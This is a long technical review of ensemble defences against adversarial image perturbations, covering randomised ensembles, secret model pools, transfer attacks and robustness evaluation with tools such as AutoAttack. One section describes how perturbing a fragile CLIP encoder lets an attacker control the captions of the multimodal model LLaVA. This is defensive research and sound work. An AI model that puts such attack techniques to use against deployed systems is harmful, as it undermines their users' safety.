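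But a very deep network is only one way to use the computation. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) found that larger adversarially trained networks could match MRBoost in both robust accuracy and computation. They concluded that boosting is obsolete for anyone who wants a robust and efficient classifier. Their own method, BARRE, keeps the ensemble but runs only one randomly chosen member for each query.

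Zhang and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. With their new loss, a single WideResNet-34-10, which is larger than ResNet-18, scored 55.4% under 20-step PGD. Also perturbing the network's weights during training raised this to 58.4%. That gain of 3.0 points was larger than the gain from the four extra ResNet-18s, and the finished network was no slower. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the 58.4% fell to 54.7% under AutoAttack. The figures for the boosted ensembles come from the same 20-step attack and would probably fall under AutoAttack too.

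Deng and Mu's comparison is less informative because their single network scored low for its architecture. Their iGAT ensemble of eight scored 46.3% under PGD and their single ResNet-18 scored 38.3%, although the ensemble was only about a fifth of the size. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 51.0% at the same budget, under an attack with the same number of steps. A well-trained single network therefore beats the ensemble, though the ensemble may still be the better choice when the model must be very small.

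Combining networks that others have already trained requires no further training, but every network still has to be run. Devvrit and colleagues tested a majority vote of three published defences. It scored 2.5 points higher than its best member and took three times the computation, though weak attacks may account for some of the gain.

The highest scores have come from single networks. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared their defence with the public leaderboard RobustBench in 2024, its best adversarially trained networks scored 74% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best iGAT ensembles had scored 40% and 19%. The leaderboard does not limit network size or training data, so this is not a comparison at equal computation, but it shows that there was much more to gain from larger networks, more data and better training than from a few extra members. An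 ensemble of the leading networks might score higher, but only by a few points if the pattern above holds.

### When one weak member spoils the rest

All of these ensembles combine their models' final answers. Some newer systems combine models at an earlier stage, where a weak member can do much more damage. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called features, and a language model uses them to write the answer. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA two encoders at once and tested whether a robust one could protect a fragile one.

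The fragile encoder was CLIP, a widely used network trained to match images with captions. FARE is a version of CLIP with some adversarial training. AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H are larger encoders adversarially trained on a huge set of web images and text. The scores below measure how closely the model's captions match human-written ones. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 100.

| Encoders | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
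|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 20.6 | 8.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 69.6 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 103.1 | 72.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 102.4 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 72.4 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 102.2 | 77.1 |

Each pair of encoders was about as robust as the weaker of the two. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G improved captions of ordinary images but removed nearly all the protection, even at 2/255. At 8/255, two robust encoders together did slightly better than either alone on captioning, but not on questions about images, where the pair averaged 31.9% accuracy and AdvXL-G alone averaged 32.1%.

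Voting and averaging probabilities both limit how far one fooled member can shift the result. A language model that reads features from two encoders has no such limit and learns how much to rely on each. CLIP's features are more useful on ordinary images, and without an attack the pair scores 125.9, almost the same as CLIP alone. The language model had probably learned to rely mostly on CLIP, so an attacker who corrupted CLIP's features could control the caption even though AdvXL-G still encoded the image correctly.

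A vote could not have protected these pairs reliably either, because two members are too few for a majority. With two robust classifiers and one fragile one, a vote would be correct as long as both robust members were right. Malik and colleagues tested only pairs, so their results don't show whether two robust encoders could outweigh CLIP in the same way. Training the language model on attacked images might also make it rely less on the fragile encoder. When they tried such training with CLIP as the only encoder, the model performed worse both with and without an attack, but the language model then had no robust features to use.

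## Does it help if the attacker cannot know which model will answer?

An ensemble that averages or votes always gives the same answer for the same image, so the attacker has a fixed target. A randomised ensemble picks a member at random to answer, so the attacker has to choose a perturbation without knowing which member it will face. In careful tests where the attacker could study all the members, random selection added at most about five percentage points of robust accuracy. Keeping the members secret can add much more, but only until the attacker obtains them or trains good substitutes.

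### Two members the attacker can see

Suppose the attacker knows both members, A and B, and the odds of the draw, but not its outcome. On some images, one perturbation fools both members, so the draw makes no difference. On others, the attacker can fool A with one perturbation and B with another, but no permitted perturbation fools both. The attacker then has to guess which member to target, and with even odds the attack fails half the time. Let s be the share of images of this second kind.

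Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in 2023 that a random draw beats both members if and only if s is larger than the gap between their adversarial risks, η_A and η_B. In that case even odds are the best choice, and the risk is

½(η_A + η_B − s)

If s is smaller than the gap between the two members' risks, the defender should use the more robust member alone. Suppose attacks succeed against each member on 50% of images and s is 10%. Choosing between them with even odds lowers the risk to 45%. If B's risk is 65%, even odds give 52.5%, which is worse than using A alone. Uneven odds such as 70:30 never beat both even odds and the more robust member alone, because the risk changes linearly as the odds move from even towards always using one member.

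### The lowest risk a random draw can reach

For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved a limit that depends only on the members' individual risks. Number the members from most to least robust, so that η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M. Whatever the odds,

risk of the randomised ensemble ≥ the smallest of η₁/1, η₂/2, …, η_M/M

If the defender picks one of k members with equal probability, the attacker can target only the least robust one. That member's risk is at least η_k, and it gives one answer in k on average, so the overall risk is at least η_k/k.

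When the odds are unequal, let b be the smallest of the ratios, so that every η_k is at least k × b. Suppose that on each image the attacker targets the member with the highest odds among those that some permitted perturbation can fool. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, let N be the number of members with odds above t. The least robust of these N members has a risk of at least N × b, so on at least that share of images the attacker causes an error with a probability above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the share of images on which the error probability exceeds t equals the ensemble's risk under this attack, and N equals the sum of the members' odds, which is one. The risk is therefore at least b.

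An ensemble can reach this limit only if no perturbation fools two of its members. A randomised ensemble is guaranteed to be at least as robust as its worst member, but an ensemble that averages logits is not.

The limit implies that a random draw gains little from weak members. Suppose one member has a risk of 0.3 and the attacker can fool each of the others on every image. The limit is then the smaller of 0.3 and 1/M, where M is the number of members. With three members, 1/3 is more than 0.3, so the defender does better by using the robust member alone. A random draw needs at least four members to do better than that, and with four the best possible risk is 0.25. Even this requires that the three weak members have no weakness in common. If two of them always fall to the same perturbation, they count as one member, and the draw is again no better than the robust member alone.

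### A result that was too good

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a randomised ensemble of two networks, only one of which is robust. They adversarially trained the first, then trained the second on images altered to fool the first. The second was not trained on attacks against itself, and an attacker can fool it on every image.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt the pair with five types of network and tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Like Pinot and colleagues, they chose the odds that gave the highest accuracy under PGD, which meant the robust network answered about 90% of queries. The last column shows results for ARC, their own attack. The ceiling is a calculation explained below.

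| Network | Robust member alone | Pair, PGD on the average loss | Ceiling for the pair | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 49.4% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 51.4% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 51.5% | 48.7% |

The ceiling on accuracy follows from how often each model answers. Wherever the attacker can fool the robust member, they can make 90% of the answers wrong. On every other image, they can fool the partner and make 10% wrong. The ResNet-20 pair can therefore be right at most 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 54.3% of the time, or about 46.5%. This calculation would have shown that the 61.1% measured with PGD was impossible.

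Pinot and colleagues had followed the usual advice for random defences, which is to attack the average over the random choices. With two members, they could compute that average exactly. But they averaged the loss, and a perturbation that nearly fools both members can have a higher average loss than one that fools one of them. PGD may therefore produce a perturbation that fools neither.

This can happen in the linear model from earlier. Suppose two perpendicular members each have a margin of 1, and the attacker has a budget of 1.2. Moving the full 1.2 directly against one member fools it and makes half the answers wrong. PGD on the average loss instead moves diagonally, which lowers each score by only 0.85, so neither member changes its answer and the test counts the image as fully robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack inconsistent if it can fail to find a harmful perturbation when one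 exists and all members start out correct. They proved that PGD on the average loss is inconsistent even for linear members.

More computation does not fix an attack that optimises the wrong objective. With ten random restarts, the measured accuracy of the ResNet-20 pair was 63.0%, slightly higher than without them, because the restarts select for a high average loss.

ARC goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one that answers most often. For each member, it estimates the nearest point at which that member's answer changes and adjusts the current perturbation just enough to reach it. It keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. Under ARC, all five pairs did worse than their robust member alone. The MRBoost paper independently reported breaking the same defence.

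Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested ARC on an ensemble that draws one of three DVERGE members at random to answer. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC. Attacks on one member rarely fool another, but the perturbations that ARC found fooled about 2.6 of the three on average. If no perturbation could fool two members at once, the ensemble would keep about two-thirds of its accuracy.

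### Training members for the draw

Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, starts with one adversarially trained network. Each new member begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on images that attack the whole randomised ensemble. These attacks also target the new member, so that it doesn't end up broken like the one in Pinot and colleagues' pair. BARRE also recomputes the best odds of choosing each member from time to time.

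The table shows results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under ARC at 8/255. The right-hand column applies the limit given above, assuming every member has the same 58% risk as the first.

| Members | BARRE | Highest accuracy the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 47.4% | 88.4% |

Adding four members gains 5.4 points, compared with 46 if the members had entirely separate weaknesses. The formula for two members gives an idea of why the gain is so small. If the first two are equally robust, a gain of 2.4 points means that s is only about 5%. The attacker can fool either member on 58% of images and rarely has to guess which one will answer.

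Most of the gain does not depend on BARRE's training method. When Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained five ResNet-20s separately and picked one at random to answer, accuracy under attack was 45.8%, 1.6 points lower than with BARRE. With four of the larger ResNet-18s, the difference was 0.7 points.

The better argument for BARRE is that it needs less computation per query. Four BARRE members were as robust as four MRBoost members (46.4% and 46.3%), but BARRE runs only one network per query instead of four. The defender still has to train and store all four.

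These figures are also for an attacker who gets only one attempt per image. If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, a model is chosen at random each time, so a perturbation that fools one member in four has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

### Secret members

One way to prevent repeated draws is to give each customer a single fixed model. In *'What's in the box?!'*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) proposed training a set of models with different weaknesses and putting a randomly chosen one in each copy of a product. An attacker who buys a copy can break its model completely, but the attack should fail against copies with a different model.

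Adversarially disjoint models are trained with a penalty that applies whenever a step along one model's gradient raises another model's loss. With three models, accuracy against attacks transferred from one model to another was 21% when training penalised only the angle between gradients, and 96% when it also included the penalty on the loss. As with TRS, perpendicular gradients at the image itself were not enough to prevent attacks from transferring.

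An earlier defence, SHIELD, classifies each photograph by a majority vote of four networks, each trained on images with a different level of JPEG compression. It also compresses small patches of every incoming image by random amounts. SHIELD does not pick a network at random, but its designers assumed that the attacker would know neither the networks' weights nor the compression. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) tested the defence against attackers who know more.

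The table shows accuracy for sets of four models. Both attacks were 20-step PGD, at about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for the disjoint models and at 16/255 on ImageNet for SHIELD.

| Models the attacker has | Disjoint models, real members | SHIELD, real members | SHIELD, the attacker's own substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 1 | 69.6% | 20.3% | 30.3% |
| 2 | 47.6% | – | 26.5% |
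| 3 | 24.4% | – | 23.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 21.4% |

The disjoint models' average accuracy falls in almost equal steps as the attacker obtains more of them. Accuracy drops to about zero on each model the attacker holds and stays near 90% or higher on the rest, so the average is close to the share of models the attacker lacks. The rows for two and three models average the combinations that Abdelnabi and Fritz list. All the protection here comes from secrecy, because no member is individually robust. An attacker who buys copies at random would need about eight purchases, on average, to collect all four models.

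Larger sets of models are harder for an attacker to collect, but also harder to keep disjoint. When the attacker had one model, average accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 64% for a set of three to 79% for a set of eight. Under an attack that uses momentum to transfer better, average accuracy reached 73.5% with five models and then stopped improving. The models the attacker lacked had become easier to fool, with their accuracy falling from 96% in the set of three to 84% in the set of eight.

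SHIELD did much worse when a single member leaked. Its designers had trained all four members from the same starting network, so they had a lot in common. After Cornelius and colleagues retrained the four from scratch, an attacker with all the members could force a particular wrong label 48.9% of the time, down from 64.3%. Accuracy barely improved, to 2.2%.

The last column is more relevant to keeping the members secret. An attacker who knew the architecture and the compression levels, but none of the weights, could train four substitute models and reduce accuracy nearly as much as by using one real member. Even one substitute cut accuracy by half. SHIELD's designers had reported a loss of only about 16 points. Cornelius and colleagues traced much of that apparent robustness to an oversight in the original code, which cropped each image before classifying it, although the attacks did not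 account for this.

Abdelnabi and Fritz assume that the attacker has no access to the training data, which rules out good substitute models. That may be reasonable for models trained on a company's private data, but it is a poor assumption for those trained on public datasets.

### A random draw from a secret pool

*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) describes a simpler scheme with no diversity training. The defender trains a pool of networks from different random starting points. The attacker gets one network at random, and a second random draw picks the network that answers. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a pool of ten networks, at three increasing attack budgets. At the largest budget, people had trouble recognising the objects in the images.

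| Who answers | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network the attacker has | 74.5% | 43.5% | 15.8% |
| A random member of the pool | 82.5% | 71.7% | 58.1% |
| A majority vote of all ten | 87.6% | 84.8% | 66.5% |

The vote beats the random draw at every budget, because the draw sends one query in ten to the network the attacker has, whereas in a vote the other networks easily outnumber it. If only one member has leaked, the draw's advantage over the vote is therefore that it takes less computation.

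However, the attack was weak. It ran for ten steps and targeted a specific wrong label. At the small budget, it failed on most images even against the network it was computed on. Targeted attacks also tend to transfer poorly between models. In the SHIELD tests, attacks computed on substitute models often caused errors but never produced the intended label.

Pools of 20 and 50 networks did about as well as the pool of ten. The paper also considers an attacker who trains substitutes. It argues that the defender can always train a new pool on similar data, so that the attacker again knows only one model, but an attacker who can train one substitute can also train dozens.

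### The attacker can train more models too

Attacking a hidden member is a lot like training a classifier. The attacker uses the available substitutes as training examples, looking for a perturbation that works on them and hoping that it generalises to the hidden model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed the problem this way in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. If the T substitutes are random samples from the same population as the target, the attacker's disadvantage compared with knowing the whole population shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

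This result does not depend on the size of the defender's pool. If one training recipe produces all the hidden members, drawing from a thousand of them should be no safer than drawing from ten, since either way the attacker needs a perturbation that works on a typical model. The defender is protected when no such perturbation exists. If the best common perturbation fools only 30% of models of that type, the attacker cannot raise the average success rate above 30% by using more substitute models.

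Liu and colleagues then measured how fast transfer improves. They drew up to 64 substitutes from public ImageNet classifiers and attacked seven other models at 8/255, aiming for a chosen wrong label. The success rate followed

success rate = α · log T + C

until it approached 100%. Each doubling of the number of substitutes therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The pattern also held for defended targets. Adding ordinary, undefended substitutes raised the success rate by more than 20 points against adversarially trained networks. Against DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it, the gain was more than 30 points.

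With a standard momentum attack, the gradients of many substitutes increasingly cancelled out and the attack stalled. The scaling law appeared only with optimisation methods that reduce this conflict, for example by favouring directions on which the substitutes agree. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded, from theory and from experiments with 54 models, that attacks transfer better with more substitutes and with more varied ones.

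Neither result comes from a test on a secret pool. Liu and colleagues attacked single public models, though an attacker faces much the same problem when a pool answers each query with one member. Disjoint models might hold up better, because their joint training makes them unlike the models an attacker would get from ordinary training. But the attacker could use the same joint training, which roughly halved DVERGE's accuracy under transfer attack.

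### Two designs from 2026

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called RESSAP, in which each classifier sees only some of the input's features and a random third of the classifiers answers each query. The paper tests it on 600 synthetic examples with ten numerical features each. The attacker sends queries to locate the boundary between flagged and accepted inputs, repeatedly halving the distance between one of each.

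This attack always succeeded against a single ordinary classifier and succeeded 32.5% of the time against RESSAP. With the random selection switched off, it succeeded 35.6% of the time, so the randomness lowered the success rate by only about three percentage points. The test was also not adaptive. A halving search goes wrong when the same input gets different answers, but an attacker who knew about the random selection could send each query several times and take the most common answer.

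The other design, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), had a more serious test. It protects a self-driving car's object detector against printed patches that make the detector overlook a stop sign. For every video frame, a generator network turns fresh random noise into ten sets of small changes to the detector's weights. This gives ten new detectors per frame, so an attacker has no fixed pool to steal. The same noise determines how pixels are shuffled within small blocks of each detector's copy of the image. The system then merges the detections.

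Drawing a new model at random for each input suits sign detection in driver assistance. The system sees the same sign in many frames and has to detect it in only a few of them, so the attacker has to keep succeeding. With a picture upload, the attacker needs to succeed only once, and every new draw gives the attacker another chance.

Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the generator and everything else except the random noise. The attacker could therefore produce substitutes from the same population as the real detectors and optimise a patch against these substitutes and the undefended detector together. The table shows how often each patch hid the sign.

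| Models used to design the patch | Undefended detector | AdROD |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended detector only | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| The undefended detector and 2 generated ones | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| The undefended detector and 10 generated ones | 22.2% | 15.3% |

Going from two substitutes to ten made the attack weaker, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues argue that one patch is harder to design when it must hide a sign from more detectors, and they treat this as a strength of AdROD. But the patch designed with ten substitutes also lost most of its effect on the undefended detector, which was one of its intended targets. It seems more likely that the optimiser stalled, perhaps because of the same gradient conflict that Liu and colleagues describe. If so, 25.7% is a lower estimate of what an informed attacker could achieve, and an attack with many substitutes and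 a better optimiser could exceed it.

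## How can a defence be tested when the attacker's strength is unknown?

A defender who does not know how strong attackers will be can vary the attack's budget, computing effort and knowledge of the defence, and record the accuracy that remains each time. These figures are still upper estimates, but the defender can check how good the attacks were. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress has been slow even on small perturbations and that non-rigorous evaluations have often hindered it.

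### Accuracy at every budget

A robustness–perturbation curve shows robust accuracy at every budget. If d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image x, the curve is

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

An image that the model gets wrong without any attack has d = 0. A minimum-norm attack estimates d for each image, so it gives the whole curve in one run. Suppose that such an attack, A, finds distances of 0, 3, 5, 12 and 14 colour levels for five images:

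| Budget, in colour levels | 0 to 2 | 3 to 4 | 5 to 11 | 12 to 13 | 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The area under this curve is 6.8 levels, the average of the five distances, because each image adds to the curve until the budget reaches that image's distance.

The whole curve of accuracy against attack budget matters because two defences' curves can cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. For example, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.1% accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while a network trained for three norms at once kept 58.9%, but the second network was more accurate at larger budgets.

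Under ℓ∞, however, they found only one pair of defences that swapped ranks at budgets above the usual one. Most of the reordering must have happened at smaller budgets, where accuracy on ordinary images affects the ranking more. The ranking at the usual budget is therefore a better guide to larger ℓ∞ budgets than the total number of rank changes suggests.

The choice of norm can matter more than the size of the budget. The defence that ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ ranked 16th under ℓ2.

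### More effort, up to a point

Evaluators can test the effect of computing effort by plotting the defence's accuracy against the number of attack steps, restarts or queries, and increasing that number until accuracy stops falling. A flat curve can mean that the attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples, or that it is stuck.

Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained networks, using seven step sizes. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps. It took longer to level off with very small steps, and the final result was no better.

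Their alternative, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the run. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, so a longer run explores for longer before narrowing its search. A tester therefore needs a separate run for each point on the effort curve and cannot read them all from one long run.

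An attack's strength also depends on its loss function. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of steps. Their best ordinary PGD settings reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with a loss they designed. Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced it to 48.5%. An effort curve based only on PGD with cross-entropy could have flattened out about six points too high.

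### From transfer attacks to adaptive attacks

For knowledge, the tester can start with an attacker who knows almost nothing and add information in stages. For an ensemble, the stages might be:

| What the attacker has | Test |
|---|---|
| An undefended model for the same task | Transfer attack from that model |
| The training method | Transfer attack from ensembles trained the same way |
| The defence's answers to queries | Search that uses only the outputs |
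| All the members and the combining rule | PGD on the combined output |
| Time to study how the defence works | Adaptive attack |

A defence's accuracy should never be higher against a better-informed attacker than against a less-informed one. If it is, the better-informed attack is faulty, as the white-box attack on ADP was.

Unlike the other tests, an adaptive attack has no fixed recipe, but the work usually follows the same course. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, divide it into four tasks:

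1. Run the defence on an image and get its class probabilities.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Take one FGSM step to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an attack of many steps.

The second task is usually the hardest, and it is where the ensemble's combining rule matters. A tester can attack a vote by replacing it with an average of the members' scores, and can attack a random draw between a few members by computing the exact expected accuracy for each perturbation. The tester must still run the finished images through the real defence. Even PGD on the true average may need strengthening, for example with the member weights that MORA uses.

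### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time, and two testers may do it differently. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- *Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss*, for 100 steps.
- *Auto-PGD with a targeted loss*, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- *FAB*, a minimum-norm attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, again with nine target classes.
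- *Square Attack*, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The second attack uses a version of their new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form this is

−(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If a model gives "cat" 5, "dog" 3 and "frog" 1 for a picture of a cat, the DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so the loss still has a usable gradient in the case where overconfidence hides the gradient of the cross-entropy.

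AutoAttack passes an image to the next attack only if the earlier ones failed, so weak models take fewer queries to test. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used an average of 192 queries per image on a model whose accuracy fell to zero at the usual ℓ∞ budget, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy.

Testing a defence with several kinds of attack helps because different defences resist different attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that kept 32.3% accuracy under its designers' PGD attack. Its accuracy fell to 8.2% under Auto-PGD and to 0.7% under FAB.

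Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten points. AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it that way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

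Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. Three of its four component attacks depend on gradients. Because AutoAttack is fixed in advance, designers can keep adjusting a defence until AutoAttack fails, perhaps without realising that they have only hidden the gradients. "Ensemble everything everywhere" and Boytsov's randomised ensemble did well under AutoAttack, then lost most of their accuracy to adaptive attacks.

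### How good was the attack?

AutoAttack gives no estimate of how much further accuracy could fall. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to measure this gap by comparing each attack with the best result that any known attack achieves on each image. Suppose a second attack, B, runs on the same five images as attack A:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
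| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 20 | 14 |

The last column gives the attack frontier, which is the lowest robustness–perturbation curve that the available attacks can produce together. An attack's optimality is

(U − area under the attack's curve) / (U − area under the frontier)

where U is the area if the attack had no effect at all. All areas stop at the budget where the frontier reaches zero, here 14 levels. With 80% accuracy on ordinary images, U is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. The frontier's area is 5.8 and attack A's is 6.8, so A's optimality is 4.4/5.4, or 81%. Attack B scores 78%, although it does better than A on image 4.

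Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models, with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. No attack scored 100%. The best ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD, scored 97.6%. FGSM scored 62.9%, so even a very crude attack can score fairly high.

The same attack could also score very differently in different software. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library, whose version made five random starts instead of one and used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1%, while another library's version scored 97%, apparently because it used the DLR loss by default. A paper that reports only an attack's name and number of steps therefore leaves out much of what determines the attack's strength.

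### The best set of attacks for a given cost

Since no single attack is best on every image, a tester should combine several, but running them all takes many queries. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) chooses a set of minimum-norm attacks that gets as close as possible to the frontier within a fixed number of queries.

The pool has seven attacks, most of them with extra versions that start from random points or aim at particular wrong classes. Each attack starts with no queries. At each step, the method gives more queries to the attack where they would raise average optimality most per added query, up to a limit of 1,000 per run. It repeats this until the total is used up. This produces three sets, which use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. A tester can begin with the smallest set and continue the same run if the answer is unclear.

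Scionis and colleagues chose the sets using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. These are the results for the largest set:

| Norm | Matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality | Matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The new sets are clearly better under ℓ2. AutoAttack left one ImageNet model with 20.3% accuracy at the usual budget, while the three sets left it with 16.8%, 15.7% and 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 points at the usual budget, although it used far fewer than 12,000 queries. The comparison of optimality is also less exact than it looks, because AutoAttack does not produce distances and Scionis and colleagues had to estimate its curve by drawing straight lines between ten budgets. There is little reason to switch from AutoAttack for the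 most common test in this literature, ℓ∞ at 8/255.

The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. If masked gradients weaken all of them in the same way, each attack will be close to the frontier and have a high optimality score, even though the true robust accuracy is much lower than the measured one. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks and does not give faithful results for defences that mask gradients or have steps without a usable gradient. Voting is such a step, so a tester would need to add other kinds of attack to evaluate ensembles that vote.

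### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to rank defences over the whole curve. They take the largest distance that any defence achieves on each image, which gives a defence frontier. Each defence's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

Suppose one defence has distances of 0, 3, 5, 7 and 14 on the five images, and another has 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The frontier is 4, 6, 6, 7 and 14, with an average of 7.4. The first defence averages 5.8 and scores 78%, while the second averages 5.6 and scores 76%. But at a budget of 5 levels, the second defence keeps 80% accuracy, compared with 40% for the first.

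Using the index therefore still involves a judgement about which budgets matter. It ranks defences by the average distance an attacker needs, so one image that is very hard to attack can offset several easy ones. The two CIFAR-10 networks that changed places under ℓ2 are an example. They scored 59.5% and 60.4%, and the network with the lower score was 12 points ahead at the usual budget. A defender who has some idea of the likely budgets would do better to look at that part of the curve.

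Scionis and colleagues suggest using the curves to reject weak defences early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an existing defence's curve after 12,000, more queries on the new one can only lower it further. This saves time, but it does not prove that the existing defence is better, because a stronger attack might lower that curve too.

### Signs of a weak attack

Several simple checks can reveal that an attack is failing.

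An attack with an unlimited budget must reduce accuracy to zero, because it can replace the image with one from another class. PGD fails this check if it attacks a majority vote directly. Published attack code can also fail. On CIFAR-10, one attack in the Foolbox library fooled the models on only 42.9% of images with no limit on the ℓ∞ perturbation. Passing is only weak evidence that an attack is strong, since an attack that succeeds with a budget of 255 colour levels may still miss most of the harmful changes within a budget of 8.

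More steps or restarts must not make an attack weaker, because the attacker can always keep the best image found so far. Cinà and colleagues' benchmark saves the best image because, they note, many implementations return the last one instead. If the defence's accuracy still rises with more steps or restarts, the attack may be optimising the wrong objective. This happened when ten restarts raised the measured accuracy of Pinot and colleagues' pair of networks.

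The tester must take the worst result for each image across all attacks, not the lowest average accuracy under any single attack. In the earlier table, attacks A and B each reduce accuracy to 40% at a budget of 8 levels. Together they reduce it to 20%, because only A fools the defence on image 3 and only B fools it on image 4.

Randomised ensembles need more careful testing, because repeated draws can produce an error even if no attack had any effect. To measure accuracy against an attacker with one attempt, the tester should choose the most harmful perturbation, then evaluate it over all the members or on new random draws.

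Zimmermann and colleagues describe indicators of attack failure by Pintor and colleagues, which monitor a gradient-based attack while it runs for problems such as vanishing gradients. They call these indicators passive and argue that researchers should also actively show that an attack is strong enough.

### A model built to be breakable

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a unit test for attacks, borrowing the programmer's term for a small check with a known correct answer. They alter the defended model so that every test image has a harmful perturbation within the budget, then see whether the attack can find it. For each image, the test works as follows:

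1. Draw many random perturbations from well inside the budget, and one or more from its outer edge.
2. Keep all of the defended network except its last layer. Replace that layer with a new one that separates the inner points from the edge points.
3. Check that the new layer classifies all of these points correctly. Every edge point is then a successful attack on the altered model.
4. Run the original attack on the altered model without changing its settings.

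An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. The tester also tries about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy.

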